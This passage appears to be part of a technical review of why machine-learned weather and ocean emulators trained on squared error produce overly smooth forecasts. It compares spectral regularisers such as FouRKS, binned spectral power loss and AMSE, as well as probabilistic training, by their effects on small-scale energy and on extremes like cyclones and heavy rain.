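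Seven of the ten models are listed as trained on squared error, and their architectures are very different. GraphCast and ECMWF's AIFS are graph networks, Aurora, FengWu, FuXi and Pangu-Weather are transformers of several designs, and SFNO uses spherical harmonics. At day 1, the ratio of forecast to ERA5 energy is near 1 for all seven out to about wavenumber 150. By day 5 the ratio drops below 0.5 near wavenumber 80 (a wavelength of 500 km), and by day 15 it drops below 0.5 near wavenumber 30 (about 1,300 km).

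The other three emulators keep their small-scale energy. Two of them, FourCastNet 3 and the ensemble version of AIFS, were trained on an ensemble score that also rewards differences between members. The third, Atlas, is a diffusion model, which generates one possible outcome at a time instead of an average, and it even has too much energy at high wavenumbers. *FourCastNet 3* agrees with Garg and colleagues about its own model, reporting that individual members match ERA5's spectrum up to the point where ERA5's energy stops.

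Not all the models fit neatly into these groups. FengWu becomes unstable in long roll-outs and has too much small-scale energy by day 15. Garg and colleagues describe Pangu-Weather at day 1 in two ways, once as having too little energy beyond wavenumber 150 and once as having too much at high wavenumbers.

They infer from the day-5 result that the typical position error has reached at least 250 km, half of the 500 km wavelength. The formula for the best amplitude implies a much smaller error, because half the energy is lost when $\exp(-s^2)=0.5$, which at 500 km is a position spread of 66 km. Squared error therefore removes half the energy of small features well before their typical position error reaches half a wavelength.

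Garg and colleagues conclude that the deficit is "overwhelmingly loss-induced", but their comparison supports this only indirectly. They never measure the unpredictable variance independently, so they have not tested whether it equals the missing energy. They show that the deficit grows with wavenumber and lead time, as it should if the theorem explains it, but a small training defect that builds up over a roll-out would grow in the same way. If each six-hour step wrongly removed 3% of the energy at some wavenumber and nothing replaced it, 89% would be left after a day and 54% after five days.

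The similarity between architectures is also weak evidence against spectral bias. It does suggest, as Garg and colleagues argue, that architecture does not cause the deficit. But Chattopadhyay and colleagues claim that spectral bias affects every type of neural network, so they would expect the same similarity.

Comparisons that change the loss and little else are more informative. AIFS and its ensemble version have the same type of architecture, about the same number of parameters, the same kinds of training data and a similar training schedule, but only the version trained on squared error loses its small scales. Garg and colleagues acknowledge that the ten emulators differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of architecture, but this pair comes close to isolating the effect of the loss.

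Subich and colleagues ran a cleaner test by taking one trained version of GraphCast and training it further on the same schedule with three different losses. Squared error and mean absolute error (the average size of the errors) both left the forecasts too smooth, although absolute error kept somewhat more energy between wavenumbers 32 and 200 at longer lead times. Only their AMSE loss, which scores a wave's amplitude separately from its position, kept the fine scales. The result for absolute error is expected, because the forecast that minimises it is the median of the possible outcomes. If the storm in the earlier example were equally likely to hit any one of three towns, the median forecast at each town would be no storm.

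Architecture and output format can also distort the spectrum, but in the cases studied they mostly add energy. *(Sparse) Attention to the Details* (Zhdanov, Lucic and colleagues, 2026) compares a probabilistic emulator called Mosaic with two altered versions, one that compresses the input onto a coarser grid and one that predicts the change in the weather instead of the next state. At 24 hours and the finest scale the 1.5° grid can represent, Mosaic's winds near the surface had 0.97 times ERA5's energy, the compressed version had 1.02 and the version that predicted changes had 1.00. Two deterministic emulators, Stormer and ArchesWeather, had 0.24 and 0.47. ArchesWeatherGen, which adds a diffusion model to a deterministic backbone of the ArchesWeather type, had 0.96. The design choices changed the ratio by at most 0.05, whereas the deterministic models were at least 0.49 below the probabilistic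 ones.

### Amplitude follows coherence during training

If the loss sets the amplitude, the amplitude should change as the network learns. Subich and colleagues tracked the amplitude in a 1° version of GraphCast, using temperature at 850 hPa (about 1.5 km up) at wavenumber 100, a wavelength of about 400 km. The outputs were random at first, but the network soon reduced the amplitude of these waves to match its low coherence. Coherence rose slowly over the 300,000 batches of single-step training, and the amplitude stayed close to it, so the forecasts regained part of their sharpness.

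Subich and colleagues summarise this by saying that networks learn to smooth fine scales faster than they learn to predict them. This is because a network can reduce an amplitude with a simple adjustment, but it must learn how a 400 km wave moves to predict where it will be in six hours.

The curves also show how spectral bias and the loss can combine to smooth a forecast. With squared error, the best amplitude equals the coherence, whether coherence is low because the atmosphere is unpredictable or because the network has not learned enough. Suppose the best possible network could reach a coherence of 0.8 at some wavenumber and a real one reaches 0.6. The best network would keep 64% of the energy and the real one 36%. Of the energy missing from the real forecast, 36 percentage points would be unavoidable with this loss and 28 would come from incomplete learning, to which spectral bias may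 contribute. Changing the loss could restore all of the missing energy, but it would not by itself correct the incomplete learning.

The spectrum of a forecast does not show this split directly, because the best achievable coherence is unknown. The GraphCast curves suggest that incomplete learning plays some role, since coherence was still rising long after the network had adjusted its amplitude. For much of training, part of the deficit therefore came from what the network had yet to learn.

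### Longer training, smoother forecasts

Most emulators have a second training phase that uses roll-outs. Developers run the network for several steps, add up the squared errors from every step and adjust the weights to reduce the total. GraphCast's roll-outs grow from one step to twelve, or three days. A three-day forecast has far more possible outcomes than a six-hour one, so its conditional mean is much smoother. The network also uses the same weights at every step, so an adjustment that smooths day 3 can affect earlier and later steps too. As Subich and colleagues extended the 1° GraphCast's training roll-outs from 6 to 72 hours, its forecasts became smoother at the longer lead times.

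Subich (2024), in *Efficient fine-tuning of 37-level GraphCast with the Canadian global deterministic analysis*, adapted GraphCast to the Canadian weather service's data, training it first on six-hour forecasts and then on roll-outs of 12 hours and one, two and three days. The model's five-day forecasts of temperature at 850 hPa became smoother as training went on, most noticeably between the two-day and three-day versions, while those from the six-hour version were still relatively sharp. Coherence also increased, so the longer training improved the forecasts' patterns as well as blurring them.

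Developers accept the blur because it lowers the error scores. Ten days ahead, the sharper six-hour version had a temperature error of 3.82 K and the blurrier three-day version 3.50 K. Using the long-term average for the date as the forecast gave an error of 3.65 K, so the six-hour version did worse than the average. The $\rho$ calculation predicts this for any realistic forecast whose correlation with the truth is below 0.5.

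The same network also smoothed more on data that it predicted less well. After the full schedule, its five-day forecasts kept about 25% of the energy at wavenumber 512 when it was trained on the Canadian data, and about 50% when it was trained on ERA5. Subich suggests that lower coherence at these scales in the Canadian version may be the cause.

Other groups have found the same effect of roll-outs. *AICON* (2026) compares two versions of an emulator trained on data from the German ICON weather model, both with a 52 km grid. The version trained further on 24-hour roll-outs had less small-scale detail than the one trained only on three-hour steps. The operational AICON does not use roll-out training. *On Neural Scaling Laws for Weather Emulation through Continual Training* (2026) reports that roll-out training reduces long-range error while making forecasts behave like ensemble means.

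FuXi may be an extreme case. It is a chain of three networks for days 0–5, 5–10 and 10–15, trained for low error at long range. In *Predicting Beyond Training Data via Extrapolation versus Translocation*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) compared its rain forecasts for April 2024 with GraphCast's. GraphCast's deficit in small-scale power grew only slightly between day 1 and day 10, but FuXi had lost power even at large scales by day 10. They suspect the cause is FuXi's architecture and its training for long lead times.

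### Is the deficit spectral bias?

In their study of an extreme rainstorm in Dubai, Sun and colleagues write that the blurring or double-penalty problem "is, in fact, the classic 'spectral bias' in deep learning". They classify it as an optimisation error, meaning that training fails to find the network's best weights. Garg and colleagues believe instead that the best weights themselves produce a blurred forecast. Better optimisation with the same loss should sharpen forecasts if Sun and colleagues are right, but only as far as the weather is predictable if Garg and colleagues are right.

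Part of this disagreement is about what "spectral bias" means. Sun and colleagues list the double penalty and long roll-outs among the contributors to spectral bias in weather models, so their term includes effects of the loss. Garg and colleagues argue mainly against blaming architectures and do not test the order in which networks learn frequencies.

The substantive disagreement concerns the first few hours of a forecast. The atmosphere has had little time to become unpredictable by then, so a large deficit would suggest a problem with learning. Here is what different groups measured:

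| Measured by | Lead time | Field | Result at small scales |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chattopadhyay and colleagues | First step, 6 or 24 hours | Wind at 250 hPa, near the jet stream | Spectrum wrong in Pangu-Weather, GraphCast and FourCastNetv2 |
| Subich and colleagues | 6 hours | All GraphCast outputs, weighted as in its loss | Clear loss of energy |
| Zhdanov and colleagues | 6 hours | Wind at 10 m | Less energy in GraphCast, Aurora and Pangu-Weather |
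| Kasteleyn and colleagues | 12 hours | Wind at 500 hPa | Under half of ERA5's energy beyond about wavenumber 120 to 150 |
| Sun and colleagues | 1 day | Rain | Clear loss of energy in GraphCast and FuXi |
| Garg and colleagues | 1 day | Height and wind at 500 hPa | Close to ERA5 up to about wavenumber 150 |

Some of these results are compatible because they concern different fields. Rain and near-surface wind have a lot of fine detail that changes within hours, while the 500 hPa height field is smooth. *HRRRCast* (2025) reports similar results at finer scales for a regional emulator. Two deterministic networks, one convolutional and one graph-based, produced maps of storm radar echoes that were noticeably blurred by six hours. Individual showers can form and disappear within that time, so even a perfect conditional mean would be blurred.

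Garg and colleagues' results are harder to reconcile with those of Kasteleyn and colleagues, since both include wind at 500 hPa and use ERA5 as the reference. Garg and colleagues used a flat Fourier transform of the latitude–longitude map, while Kasteleyn and colleagues used spherical waves, which may explain part of the difference. Garg and colleagues also plot their ratios for height and put the wind ratios in a supplement. Five of the six measurements show a deficit within a day, so an early deficit at wavelengths below about 300 km is probably real, but near 500 km most of the deficit at five days develops after the first day.

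Roll-out training cannot explain all of the early deficit. The released version of GraphCast was trained on roll-outs of up to three days, which may have smoothed even its six-hour forecasts. But Pangu-Weather uses separate networks for lead times of 1, 3, 6 and 24 hours, all trained without roll-outs, and still has a deficit at the first step. The 1° version of GraphCast also smoothed its six-hour forecasts before its roll-out training began.

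Subich and colleagues found that GraphCast barely smooths temperature 2 m above the ground at any lead time they examined. Much of this field's fine detail comes from mountains and valleys, and the network always receives a map of elevation as input. The result rules out only the simple claim that networks neglect small spatial scales as such, since this field would then be as blurred as the others. It fits the loss explanation, because detail tied to terrain is predictable, and it also fits spectral bias in response frequency, which should spare features that stay in place.

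Another observation suggests a training problem. Chattopadhyay and colleagues report that the error in the spectrum is larger for fields such as the 500 hPa height than for relative humidity. Humidity has more fine structure and is usually harder to predict, so if the loss were the only cause, we would expect humidity to have the larger error. The height field has very little energy at small scales, so training may end before the network corrects its errors there.

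The strongest evidence for a training problem is still the U-Net that Chattopadhyay and colleagues trained on a simplified atmosphere, which missed the small scales after a single step of 4.8 hours although the next state was almost fully determined. When they added a spectral regulariser to the loss, a network of about the same size matched the true spectrum after one step, so the U-Net's size alone does not explain the deficit. But they trained the U-Net by plain gradient descent with a learning rate of only $10^{-9}$, so it may have stopped far from its best weights. The experiment shows that incomplete training can cause a small-scale deficit without chaos, but not how large that effect is in an emulator such as GraphCast, which has several hundred times as many parameters and had a much longer training schedule.

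## How do spectral regularisers restore small scales, and what do they do for extremes?

A spectral regulariser is an extra term in the training loss that grows as the forecast's power spectrum departs from the target's. It gave the small U-Net the right spectrum after one step of the simplified atmosphere. Under squared error alone, a network lowers its loss by shrinking waves that it places badly, and the extra term penalises that shrinking. In weather and ocean emulation, the regulariser puts energy back into weak components, whereas in statistics spectral regularisation usually means damping components with small eigenvalues so that noise in them does not spoil the solution.

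A useful spectral regulariser has to weight the Fourier coefficients differently or ignore part of the information in them. *Binned Spectral Power Loss for Improved Prediction of Chaotic Systems* (Chakraborty, Mohan and Maulik, 2025) points out that the squared differences between all the coefficients of two fields add up to the ordinary squared error, so a term that simply sums them has no effect.

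### A penalty above a chosen wavenumber

Chattopadhyay and colleagues ignore both the low wavenumbers and the positions of the waves. They take the Fourier transform of a field along each circle of latitude, keep only the size of each coefficient and average the sizes over latitude. If $A_k$ is the result for the true next state $X$ and $\hat A_k$ the result for the forecast $\hat X$, the loss for one forecast in their FouRKS method is

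$$L=\lVert X-\hat X\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_{k\ge k_T}\left(A_k-\hat A_k\right)^2$$

The first term is ordinary squared error. The second applies only at and above the threshold wavenumber $k_T$, which is 30 for the simplified atmosphere and 40 for ERA5. These thresholds and the weight $\lambda=0.8$ were chosen by trial and error.

Other groups have used different settings. *OceanNet* (2023), an emulator of sea-surface height in regional oceans, uses the same kind of regulariser with a threshold of 100, also found by trial and error. It sums the loss over two forecast steps. *Simultaneous emulation and downscaling with physically-consistent deep learning-based regional ocean emulators* (2025) uses a spectral term without a threshold, which worked best with a fifth of the total weight.

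NeuralGCM, the hybrid of a physics solver and neural networks, has a related term in its loss. According to *Neural General Circulation Models for Weather and Climate* (2023), this term compares the square root of the energy at each wavenumber, with cutoffs of 42, 80 and 120 for grids of 2.8°, 1.4° and 0.7°. In the published formula the cutoff is the upper limit of the sum, which would leave out the finest scales, although Subich and colleagues describe the term as acting only at high wavenumbers. NeuralGCM also trains on a squared error computed from smoothed fields, and its physics solver should produce fine detail by itself, so Subich and colleagues consider it unclear which of these features keeps its forecasts sharp.

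### Error growth in a roll-out

Getting one step right does not guarantee a good forecast many steps later. Let $e_n$ be the error after $n$ steps, $d$ the new error that the network adds at each step and $g$ the factor by which a step multiplies the existing error. Then, roughly,

$$e_{n+1}=g\,e_n+d$$

If $g$ is 1.2, the error after 30 steps is about 1,180 times $d$. Halving $d$ reduces the error to about 590 times the original $d$, but lowering $g$ to 1.1 reduces it to about 165 times, because the growth of old errors matters more than the size of new ones in a long roll-out.

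Chattopadhyay and colleagues therefore combine the regulariser with two other components. One is a Runge–Kutta layer, a standard scheme for solving equations of motion numerically. The network $N$ learns to predict the change in the state rather than the next state, and the layer evaluates it four times per step:

$$i_1=N(X),\quad i_2=N\!\left(X+\tfrac12 i_1\right),\quad i_3=N\!\left(X+\tfrac12 i_2\right),\quad i_4=N(X+i_3)$$

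The forecast is $X+\frac16(i_1+2i_2+2i_3+i_4)$.

The other component is a spectrum correction applied during the roll-out. Every two simulated days, it retrains the network's last two layers until the forecast's spectrum matches the training data's average spectrum above wavenumber 20 (simplified atmosphere) or 30 (ERA5). It needs no new data because this average hardly changes over time. A separate U-Net, corrected in the same way, produces small-scale detail from the large-scale part of the field.

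They then tested the components on the simplified atmosphere, separately and together:

| Version | Forecast error in a roll-out |
|---|---|
| Plain U-Net | Unphysical fields after 100 days |
| Runge–Kutta layer only | Slower growth for about 30 days, unphysical by day 60 |
| Regulariser only | Faster growth than the plain U-Net |
| Regulariser and Runge–Kutta layer | Stable for about 30 days, unphysical by day 60 |
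| All three components | Bounded for about 200 days |

The regulariser alone corrected the spectrum of the first step but made the forecast worse from then on. Chattopadhyay and colleagues say that the reason is not immediately clear. One possibility is that the regulariser sets the size of the small waves but not their positions, so some of the restored detail may be in the wrong place. Another is that a smooth network damps all small ripples, including erroneous ones, which keeps $g$ low, while a network with realistic small scales lets small errors grow, as the real atmosphere does. Subich and colleagues' result with a different method fits the second explanation. After they sharpened GraphCast, forecasts that started at different times drifted further apart than before.

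With all three components, the emulator of the simplified atmosphere ran for 300,000 days, or about 820 years, with the right average winds and dominant patterns of variability. A version trained on three ERA5 fields at 2° ran for ten years and reproduced the average 500 hPa height at each latitude. Its spectrum also matched ERA5's after ten years, but this is weak evidence because the correction adjusts the spectrum every two days. The ERA5 version had no seasonal cycle, and neither experiment measured storms or other extremes.

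Not every emulator fits Chattopadhyay and colleagues' view that spectral bias causes the instability. In their tests, FourCastNet, GraphCast and the one-hour version of Pangu-Weather blew up. The 24-hour version of Pangu-Weather did not, but its average upper-level winds near the equator were strong when they should have been close to zero. They suggest that GraphCast may have failed for another reason, because its spectral error stayed roughly constant before it blew up. ACE2-ERA5 has lost most of its small-scale rain variance, yet it ran stably from 1940 to 2020 in the tests of *Stochastic climate emulation at reduced cost with ACE2.5-ERA5*. The observed sea-surface temperatures it receives throughout the run may help to keep it stable.

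### Ratios instead of differences

The FouRKS regulariser compares absolute amplitudes, so the most energetic waves above the threshold still contribute most to the penalty. If a forecast of the simplified atmosphere had half the true energy at each end of the spectrum, the energy error would be about a million times larger at the energetic end.

Chakraborty and colleagues compare ratios instead. They sort the waves into bands of similar wavenumber and calculate the average energy in each band, $E_f$ for the forecast and $E_v$ for the truth. Their binned spectral power (BSP) loss for one variable is

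$$L_{\text{BSP}}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(1-\frac{E_f(i)+\epsilon}{E_v(i)+\epsilon}\right)^2$$

where $N$ is the number of bands and $\epsilon$ is a small constant that stops nearly empty bands from dominating. They add this term, multiplied by a weight, to the squared error. A forecast with half the true energy in a band adds 0.25 to the sum, whether the band holds most of the energy or almost none. The loss is lopsided, however. A band with no energy adds 1, and a band with ten times too much adds 81.

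They use the kernel theory of training to show how this affects learning. Let $\hat f(k)$ be the Fourier coefficient of the network's output at wavenumber $k$ and $\Theta(k)$ the learning rate that the kernel assigns to that wavenumber. Squared error moves the coefficient towards its target at the rate $\Theta(k)$. Under the BSP loss, without bands and with $\epsilon=0$, the coefficient instead changes as

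$$\frac{d\hat f}{dt}\approx\Theta(k)\,\frac{E_v-E_f}{E_v^2}\,\hat f$$

When the energy is nearly right, the amplitude error in this equation shrinks at a rate proportional to $\Theta(k)/E_v(k)$. If $\Theta$ falls as $1/k^2$, as it does on a circle, and the energy falls as $1/k^3$, this rate grows in proportion to $k$. The network would then correct its small-scale amplitudes first, which reverses the usual order.

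The equation also multiplies $\hat f$ by a real number, so it can make a wave taller or shorter but cannot move its crests or create a wave that is absent. The BSP loss relies on squared error to put the waves in the right place, which is why Chakraborty and colleagues keep both terms. Their derivation treats the network as a function of position, so it applies better to a network fitting a curve than to a weather emulator.

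They tested the loss on one curve-fitting problem and four flows:

| Test | Squared error only | With the BSP loss |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of ten sine waves | Final error 0.202 | 0.018 at the best weight |
| Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation, a one-dimensional chaotic system | Forecast error 0.211 | 0.131 to 0.163, depending on $\epsilon$ |
| Two-dimensional turbulence | Unstable in long roll-outs | Stable, with the best spectrum over 900 steps |
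| Three-dimensional turbulence | Slight deficit at small scales | Closer match at small scales |
| Air flow behind a wing | Spectrum already close to the truth | Marginal improvement |

The first test repeats the sine-wave experiment of Rahaman and colleagues, so it shows that a loss term can counteract spectral bias in the strict sense. The weight mattered, though, and at 0.1 the BSP loss did no better than squared error. A FouRKS-type regulariser reduced the error to 0.081 at a weight of 1 but did worse than squared error at the other four weights tested.

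The one-dimensional chaotic system shows a trade-off between accuracy and realism. Forecasts were most accurate with the largest $\epsilon$, which mostly ignores the weakest waves. With $\epsilon=0$ they were less accurate, but the error in the spectrum was about 3,000 times smaller. In two-dimensional turbulence, the BSP loss brought the distributions of velocity, vorticity and dissipation closer to the truth than any alternative did, but it did not make the forecasts correlate noticeably better with the truth.

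The gains were smaller where the plain network already did well. In the three-dimensional test, the plain network had 90 million parameters, and Chakraborty and colleagues attribute its modest deficit to this size. The BSP loss also improved the tails of the velocity-gradient distribution in this test, which represent rare, intense, localised events. This is the closest their experiments come to weather extremes, and they did not test the loss on weather data.

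### Separating amplitude from position

Subich and colleagues changed squared error itself instead of adding a term to it. At each wavenumber, the squared error splits exactly into two parts. With $P_x$ and $P_y$ for the energies of forecast and truth and $C$ for their coherence, it equals

$$\left(\sqrt{P_x}-\sqrt{P_y}\right)^2+2\sqrt{P_xP_y}\,(1-C)$$

The first part measures the error in amplitude and the second the error in pattern. But the second part also contains the forecast's amplitude, so a forecast that places its waves badly can lower it by making them smaller. Their adjusted mean squared error (AMSE) removes this option by replacing $\sqrt{P_xP_y}$ with the larger of the two energies:

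$$\left(\sqrt{P_x}-\sqrt{P_y}\right)^2+2\max(P_x,P_y)\,(1-C)$$

As an example, take a wave with a true amplitude of 1 and a coherence of 0.5:

| Forecast amplitude | Squared error | AMSE |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.25 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1.5 | 1.75 | 2.50 |

Squared error is lowest when the forecast has half the true amplitude, while AMSE is lowest when it has the full amplitude. AMSE is zero only for a perfect forecast, and it has no threshold or weight to tune.

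Subich and colleagues started from the published 0.25° GraphCast and trained it further with AMSE, first on single six-hour steps and then on roll-outs that grew to three days. This took 26 GPU-days, while training a model of similar size from scratch takes about a GPU-year. Since the network recovered its small scales after so little extra training, it must already have learned most of what it needed to produce them. This is good evidence that squared error, rather than the order in which the network learned frequencies, caused most of the loss of small-scale energy.

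GraphCast's reported effective resolution at five days improved from 1,250 km to 160 km with sharpening, but the two figures measure different things. The first uses the 25% cutoff for lost energy. The sharpened model loses only a little energy at intermediate scales and recovers it at finer ones, so small changes in that cutoff would give very different answers. The second figure is therefore the wavelength below which the sharpened model has too much energy in longer forecasts, about 160 km. A version trained only on single steps had too much energy below about 450 km, and its forecasts were less accurate at all scales.

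Restoring the energy had little effect on average accuracy. Subich and colleagues grouped nine forecasts with staggered start times into an improvised ensemble and calculated its continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which compares the whole ensemble with what happened. Lower scores are better. For temperature at 850 hPa five days ahead, the AMSE version improved the score from 0.691 to 0.653, but a version trained further on mean absolute error reached 0.654 while remaining much smoother. For wind at the same height, the original model scored 1.340, the AMSE version 1.341 and the absolute-error version 1.313.

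AMSE takes little enough compute to use as a last stage of training. *On Neural Scaling Laws for Weather Emulation through Continual Training* describes a large transformer emulator trained with AMSE in the final phase, while the learning rate was lowered to zero. That phase could be used for roll-out training instead, so the same partly trained network could produce a sharper model with AMSE or a smoother one with roll-out training.

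### Why the right spectrum can give the wrong peak

A spectrum does not record where the crests of the waves lie, but a peak exists only where crests coincide. A row of 10,000 grid cells that contains a single 1 and is 0 everywhere else is the sum of 10,000 Fourier components of equal size, whose crests all meet at the cell containing the 1. Shifting each component by a random amount leaves the spectrum unchanged but removes the spike. The squares of the values still add up to 1, but they are now spread over 10,000 cells, so a typical value is 0.01 and the largest is usually about 0.04. A loss that compared only spectra would therefore be zero both for a perfect forecast and for one that missed 96% of the peak.

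The example is extreme, but the same problem affects global weather maps. The spectrum averages over the whole globe, so surplus detail over one ocean can compensate for a storm missing over another. *High-Resolution Climate Projections Using Diffusion-Based Downscaling of a Lightweight Climate Emulator* (2026) describes a related failure in a method that adds fine detail to coarse climate fields. Its output had a realistic spectrum at large scales but did not agree well with the coarse input.

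Restoring energy restores a peak if the crests of the waves still line up there. Blurring a storm shrinks its short waves without shifting them, so scaling them back up rebuilds the storm. AMSE comes close to doing this. If all possible outcomes have about the same spectrum, the forecast with the lowest expected AMSE is the conditional mean with its energy scaled up to a realistic level at every wavenumber. This is because the conditional mean has the pattern most coherent with the outcome on average, and the amplitude part of the loss is smallest when the energy is realistic.

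If the only uncertainty about a storm is a bell-shaped spread around its most likely position, the conditional mean is a blurred storm centred there, and scaling it up gives a full-strength storm. But for the earlier storm that will hit either town A or town B, the conditional mean has a half-strength storm at each. Two well-separated half-strength storms contain half the small-scale energy of one full storm, so restoring the full energy multiplies their heights by $\sqrt2$. The forecast then has the right spectrum but shows two storms at about 71% strength, when only one full-strength storm will occur. Spectral losses should therefore work best on extremes that are certain to occur and whose position is roughly known.

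### Cyclones, wind, heat and rain

The results for GraphCast fit this expectation. Subich and colleagues compared the original model with the AMSE version for 2022:

| Extreme | Original GraphCast | After AMSE training |
|---|---|---|
| Tropical cyclone intensity | Weaker than in the HRES analyses, increasingly so at longer lead times | As strong as in the HRES analyses |
| Tropical cyclone position | Similar | Similar |
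| Surface wind at North American stations, 5 days ahead | Too weak, especially in summer | Close to the HRES analyses |
| Surface temperature at the same stations | Realistic | Unchanged |

The method is well suited to hurricanes that already exist at the start of a forecast, because their tracks are fairly predictable and the original model mainly got their strength wrong. It had little room to improve temperature extremes, because training on squared error barely smooths temperature.

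AMSE brings a forecast only up to the level of its training data. At the stations, 2% of observed winter winds were stronger than about 11.5 m/s, but the corresponding threshold in the HRES analyses was about 10 m/s. An emulator that matched the analyses perfectly would therefore still fall about 13% short of the observations.

Rain benefited least. The AMSE version had worse probabilistic scores than the original at short lead times and only slightly better ones at long lead times. Subich and colleagues explain that rain is patchy and never negative, so its Fourier coefficients do not behave like normally distributed random numbers, and the split into amplitude and coherence is only meaningful when they do. A rain field is closer to the row with the spike than to a smooth wave pattern.

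Dunstan, Strickson and colleagues (2025) independently tested AMSE on FastNet, a graph network from the UK Met Office and the Alan Turing Institute with a 1° grid. After training the model on squared error, they fine-tuned it with a version of AMSE that gives more weight to high wavenumbers. Root-mean-square errors rose by only a few percent, and the model kept much more energy between wavenumbers 10 and 100. For Hurricane Ian, the fine-tuned model forecast the peak winds more accurately from about five days ahead. Both models underestimated the fall in pressure at the storm's centre, probably because of the coarse grid.

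One hurricane is limited evidence, so they also examined all events in 2022 with ERA5 winds above 30 m/s at 850 hPa. Three days ahead, both versions tended to underestimate these winds. The AMSE version forecast strong winds more often than the other, with signs that it sometimes overestimated them.

Wind forecasts are too weak partly because models average over possible wind directions, as well as over possible positions. Models store wind as an eastward and a northward component. If the wind is equally likely to blow at 20 m/s from either of two directions 60° apart, the average vector has a speed of only 17.3 m/s. Dunstan and colleagues therefore trained another version of FastNet with a loss that scores speed and direction separately, giving speed five times the weight. The forecast speeds moved closer to the true distribution, but the highest were still too low.

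### When regularisers leave or create false detail

FastNet also shows that a forecast can get a good spectral score for the wrong reason. Its spectra have a spurious rise near wavenumber 100, which matches the 2° spacing of the network's internal mesh. The rise grows during the forecast, while blurring removes energy from the same scales. For temperature at 850 hPa and humidity at 700 hPa, the two errors partly cancelled, and the overall spectral score improved with lead time even though the forecasts got worse. Dunstan and colleagues saw the same rise in the version trained with AMSE.

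Adding the horizontal gradients of each field to the loss almost eliminated the rise and removed a honeycomb pattern from maps of the wind around Storm Ciarán in November 2023. The gradients had to be included from the start of training, because adding them only in the final stage increased forecast errors quickly, long before the false detail disappeared. Including them from the start also increased errors somewhat, but the final FastNet, which combines all the changes, has errors very similar to those of the version trained on squared error.

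A mesh coarser than the grid may also limit what changing the loss can achieve. Zhdanov and colleagues argue that compressing weather data onto such a mesh destroys information irreversibly. In their experiment, the network with the coarser mesh still had about the right amount of small-scale energy, so the lost information would be about where the detail belongs, which a spectral loss cannot supply.

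Some emulators need a spectral term to remove energy. *Vernier* (2026) predicts surface wind at scales below a kilometre from a coarser estimate, and is trained on weather-station data. Its spectral loss applies only where the forecast has more than 2.5 times the small-scale power of that estimate. Without this term, the model had its lowest wind-speed error but the most false detail, because it copied much of its detail from an embedding, a set of learned numbers it receives as input. On flat terrain, the embedding explained 71% of the detail the model added between 200 and 800 m.

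The same problem occurs in emulators trained on ensemble scores. The CRPS scores each grid point separately and does not constrain the spatial pattern, so a model trained on it alone tends to have too much energy at small scales. ACE2.5-ERA5, a probabilistic successor to ACE2-ERA5, is trained with an added spectral term that compares both the energy and the positions of the waves. It keeps 86% of ERA5's rain power at the small scales where ACE2-ERA5 kept 36%, and it reproduces how often more than 100 mm of rain falls in a day. According to *Stochastic climate emulation at reduced cost with ACE2.5-ERA5*, the spectral term suppresses small-scale noise, while training on samples instead of averages removes the incentive to smooth.

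*On the sensitivity of machine-learned probabilistic weather forecast models* (2026) compared several losses for ensemble emulators. Every loss that treated scales separately gave more realistic fields than a loss that treated them all together. Adding a spectral term helped less than using a loss that gave each scale its own weight.

### Ocean emulators

The small-scale deficit is at least as large in ocean emulators, where the eddies that hold much of the energy are only 100 to 250 km across. *QuantAtlas-OM* (2026) includes a comparison of how much kinetic energy several emulators keep at these scales after a 120-day roll-out:

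| Current | U-Net | Fourier neural operator | QuantAtlas-OM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kuroshio | 0.2% | 8% | 44% |
| Gulf Stream | 1.3% | 11% | 57% |
| Agulhas | 6% | 20% | 86% |

Even QuantAtlas-OM, which its developers designed to counter spectral bias, loses more than half of the eddy energy in the Kuroshio. A finer grid does not solve the problem either. The *Samudra 2* (2026) emulator was trained at several resolutions, and its energy deficit grows with wavenumber at each one. Its developers regard this as typical of emulators trained on squared error.

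A regulariser that acts only above a threshold wavenumber would not correct every ocean emulator. In *HClimRep-Ocean* (2026), the deficit in temperature grows towards small scales as usual, but surface kinetic energy is too low by a roughly constant factor at every scale. The spectra after 15 and 30 days are almost the same, so most of the energy is lost early in the roll-out. The developers attribute this partly to the emulator's lack of random forcing by the weather, which supplies energy to the ocean. A spectral loss could force the network to produce this energy, but it would not provide information about when or where the wind blows.

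Oceans also make spectral losses harder to calculate. A Fourier transform needs a value at every grid point, including those on land. If a program fills the land with zeros, the jump at each coast adds spurious energy at all wavenumbers. Irregular grids, such as the triangular mesh of HClimRep-Ocean, are another obstacle. Chakraborty and colleagues had to interpolate their wing data to a regular grid to apply the BSP loss, and they suspect that this is why the improvement was so small. Subich and colleagues suggest that wavelets, which are localised waves, could replace spherical harmonics on grids of limited extent.

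Another option is to replace squared error with an ensemble loss. *Stochastic Emulation of a Fully Coupled Preindustrial E3SMv3 Simulation* (2026) describes SamudrACE, a coupled ocean and atmosphere emulator. Its developers trained the ocean component first on squared error and then on an ensemble loss, and the average relative error of the ocean spectra fell from 10.1% to 4.7% for temperature and from 8.4% to 5.7% for sea-surface height. The ocean spectra remained less accurate than those of the atmosphere in the same run, which the developers suspect is partly because of the zeros along the coasts.

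## Do probabilistic emulators avoid the smoothing?

Suppose a storm is equally likely to bring a town 10 mm of rain tomorrow or to miss it completely. An emulator trained on squared error forecasts 5 mm, an amount that will not fall. A probabilistic emulator draws a random sample from the possible outcomes, so it forecasts 0 mm on about half of its runs and 10 mm on the other half. No run contains a weakened storm, and an ensemble of many runs gives the probability of each outcome.

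As in the earlier example of the two towns, forecasting one definite outcome gives twice the squared error of forecasting the average, here 50 instead of 25. Averaging 50 samples reduces the error to 25.5, but the forecast is then about 5 mm again.

Sampling also removes a constraint of squared error, under which a wave's best amplitude depends on its coherence. In a correct ensemble, every member has realistic waves, but the positions of the crests differ between members. A less skilful network should therefore produce a wider ensemble whose members are just as sharp.

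### Scoring an ensemble

Forecasters usually judge ensembles by the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), and some developers also train on it. For a single quantity, such as the rain in the town, it is

$$\text{CRPS}=\mathbb{E}|X-y|-\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}|X-X'|$$

where $y$ is what happened and $X$ and $X'$ are two independent samples from the forecast. The first term is the average miss, and the second is a credit for samples that differ from each other.

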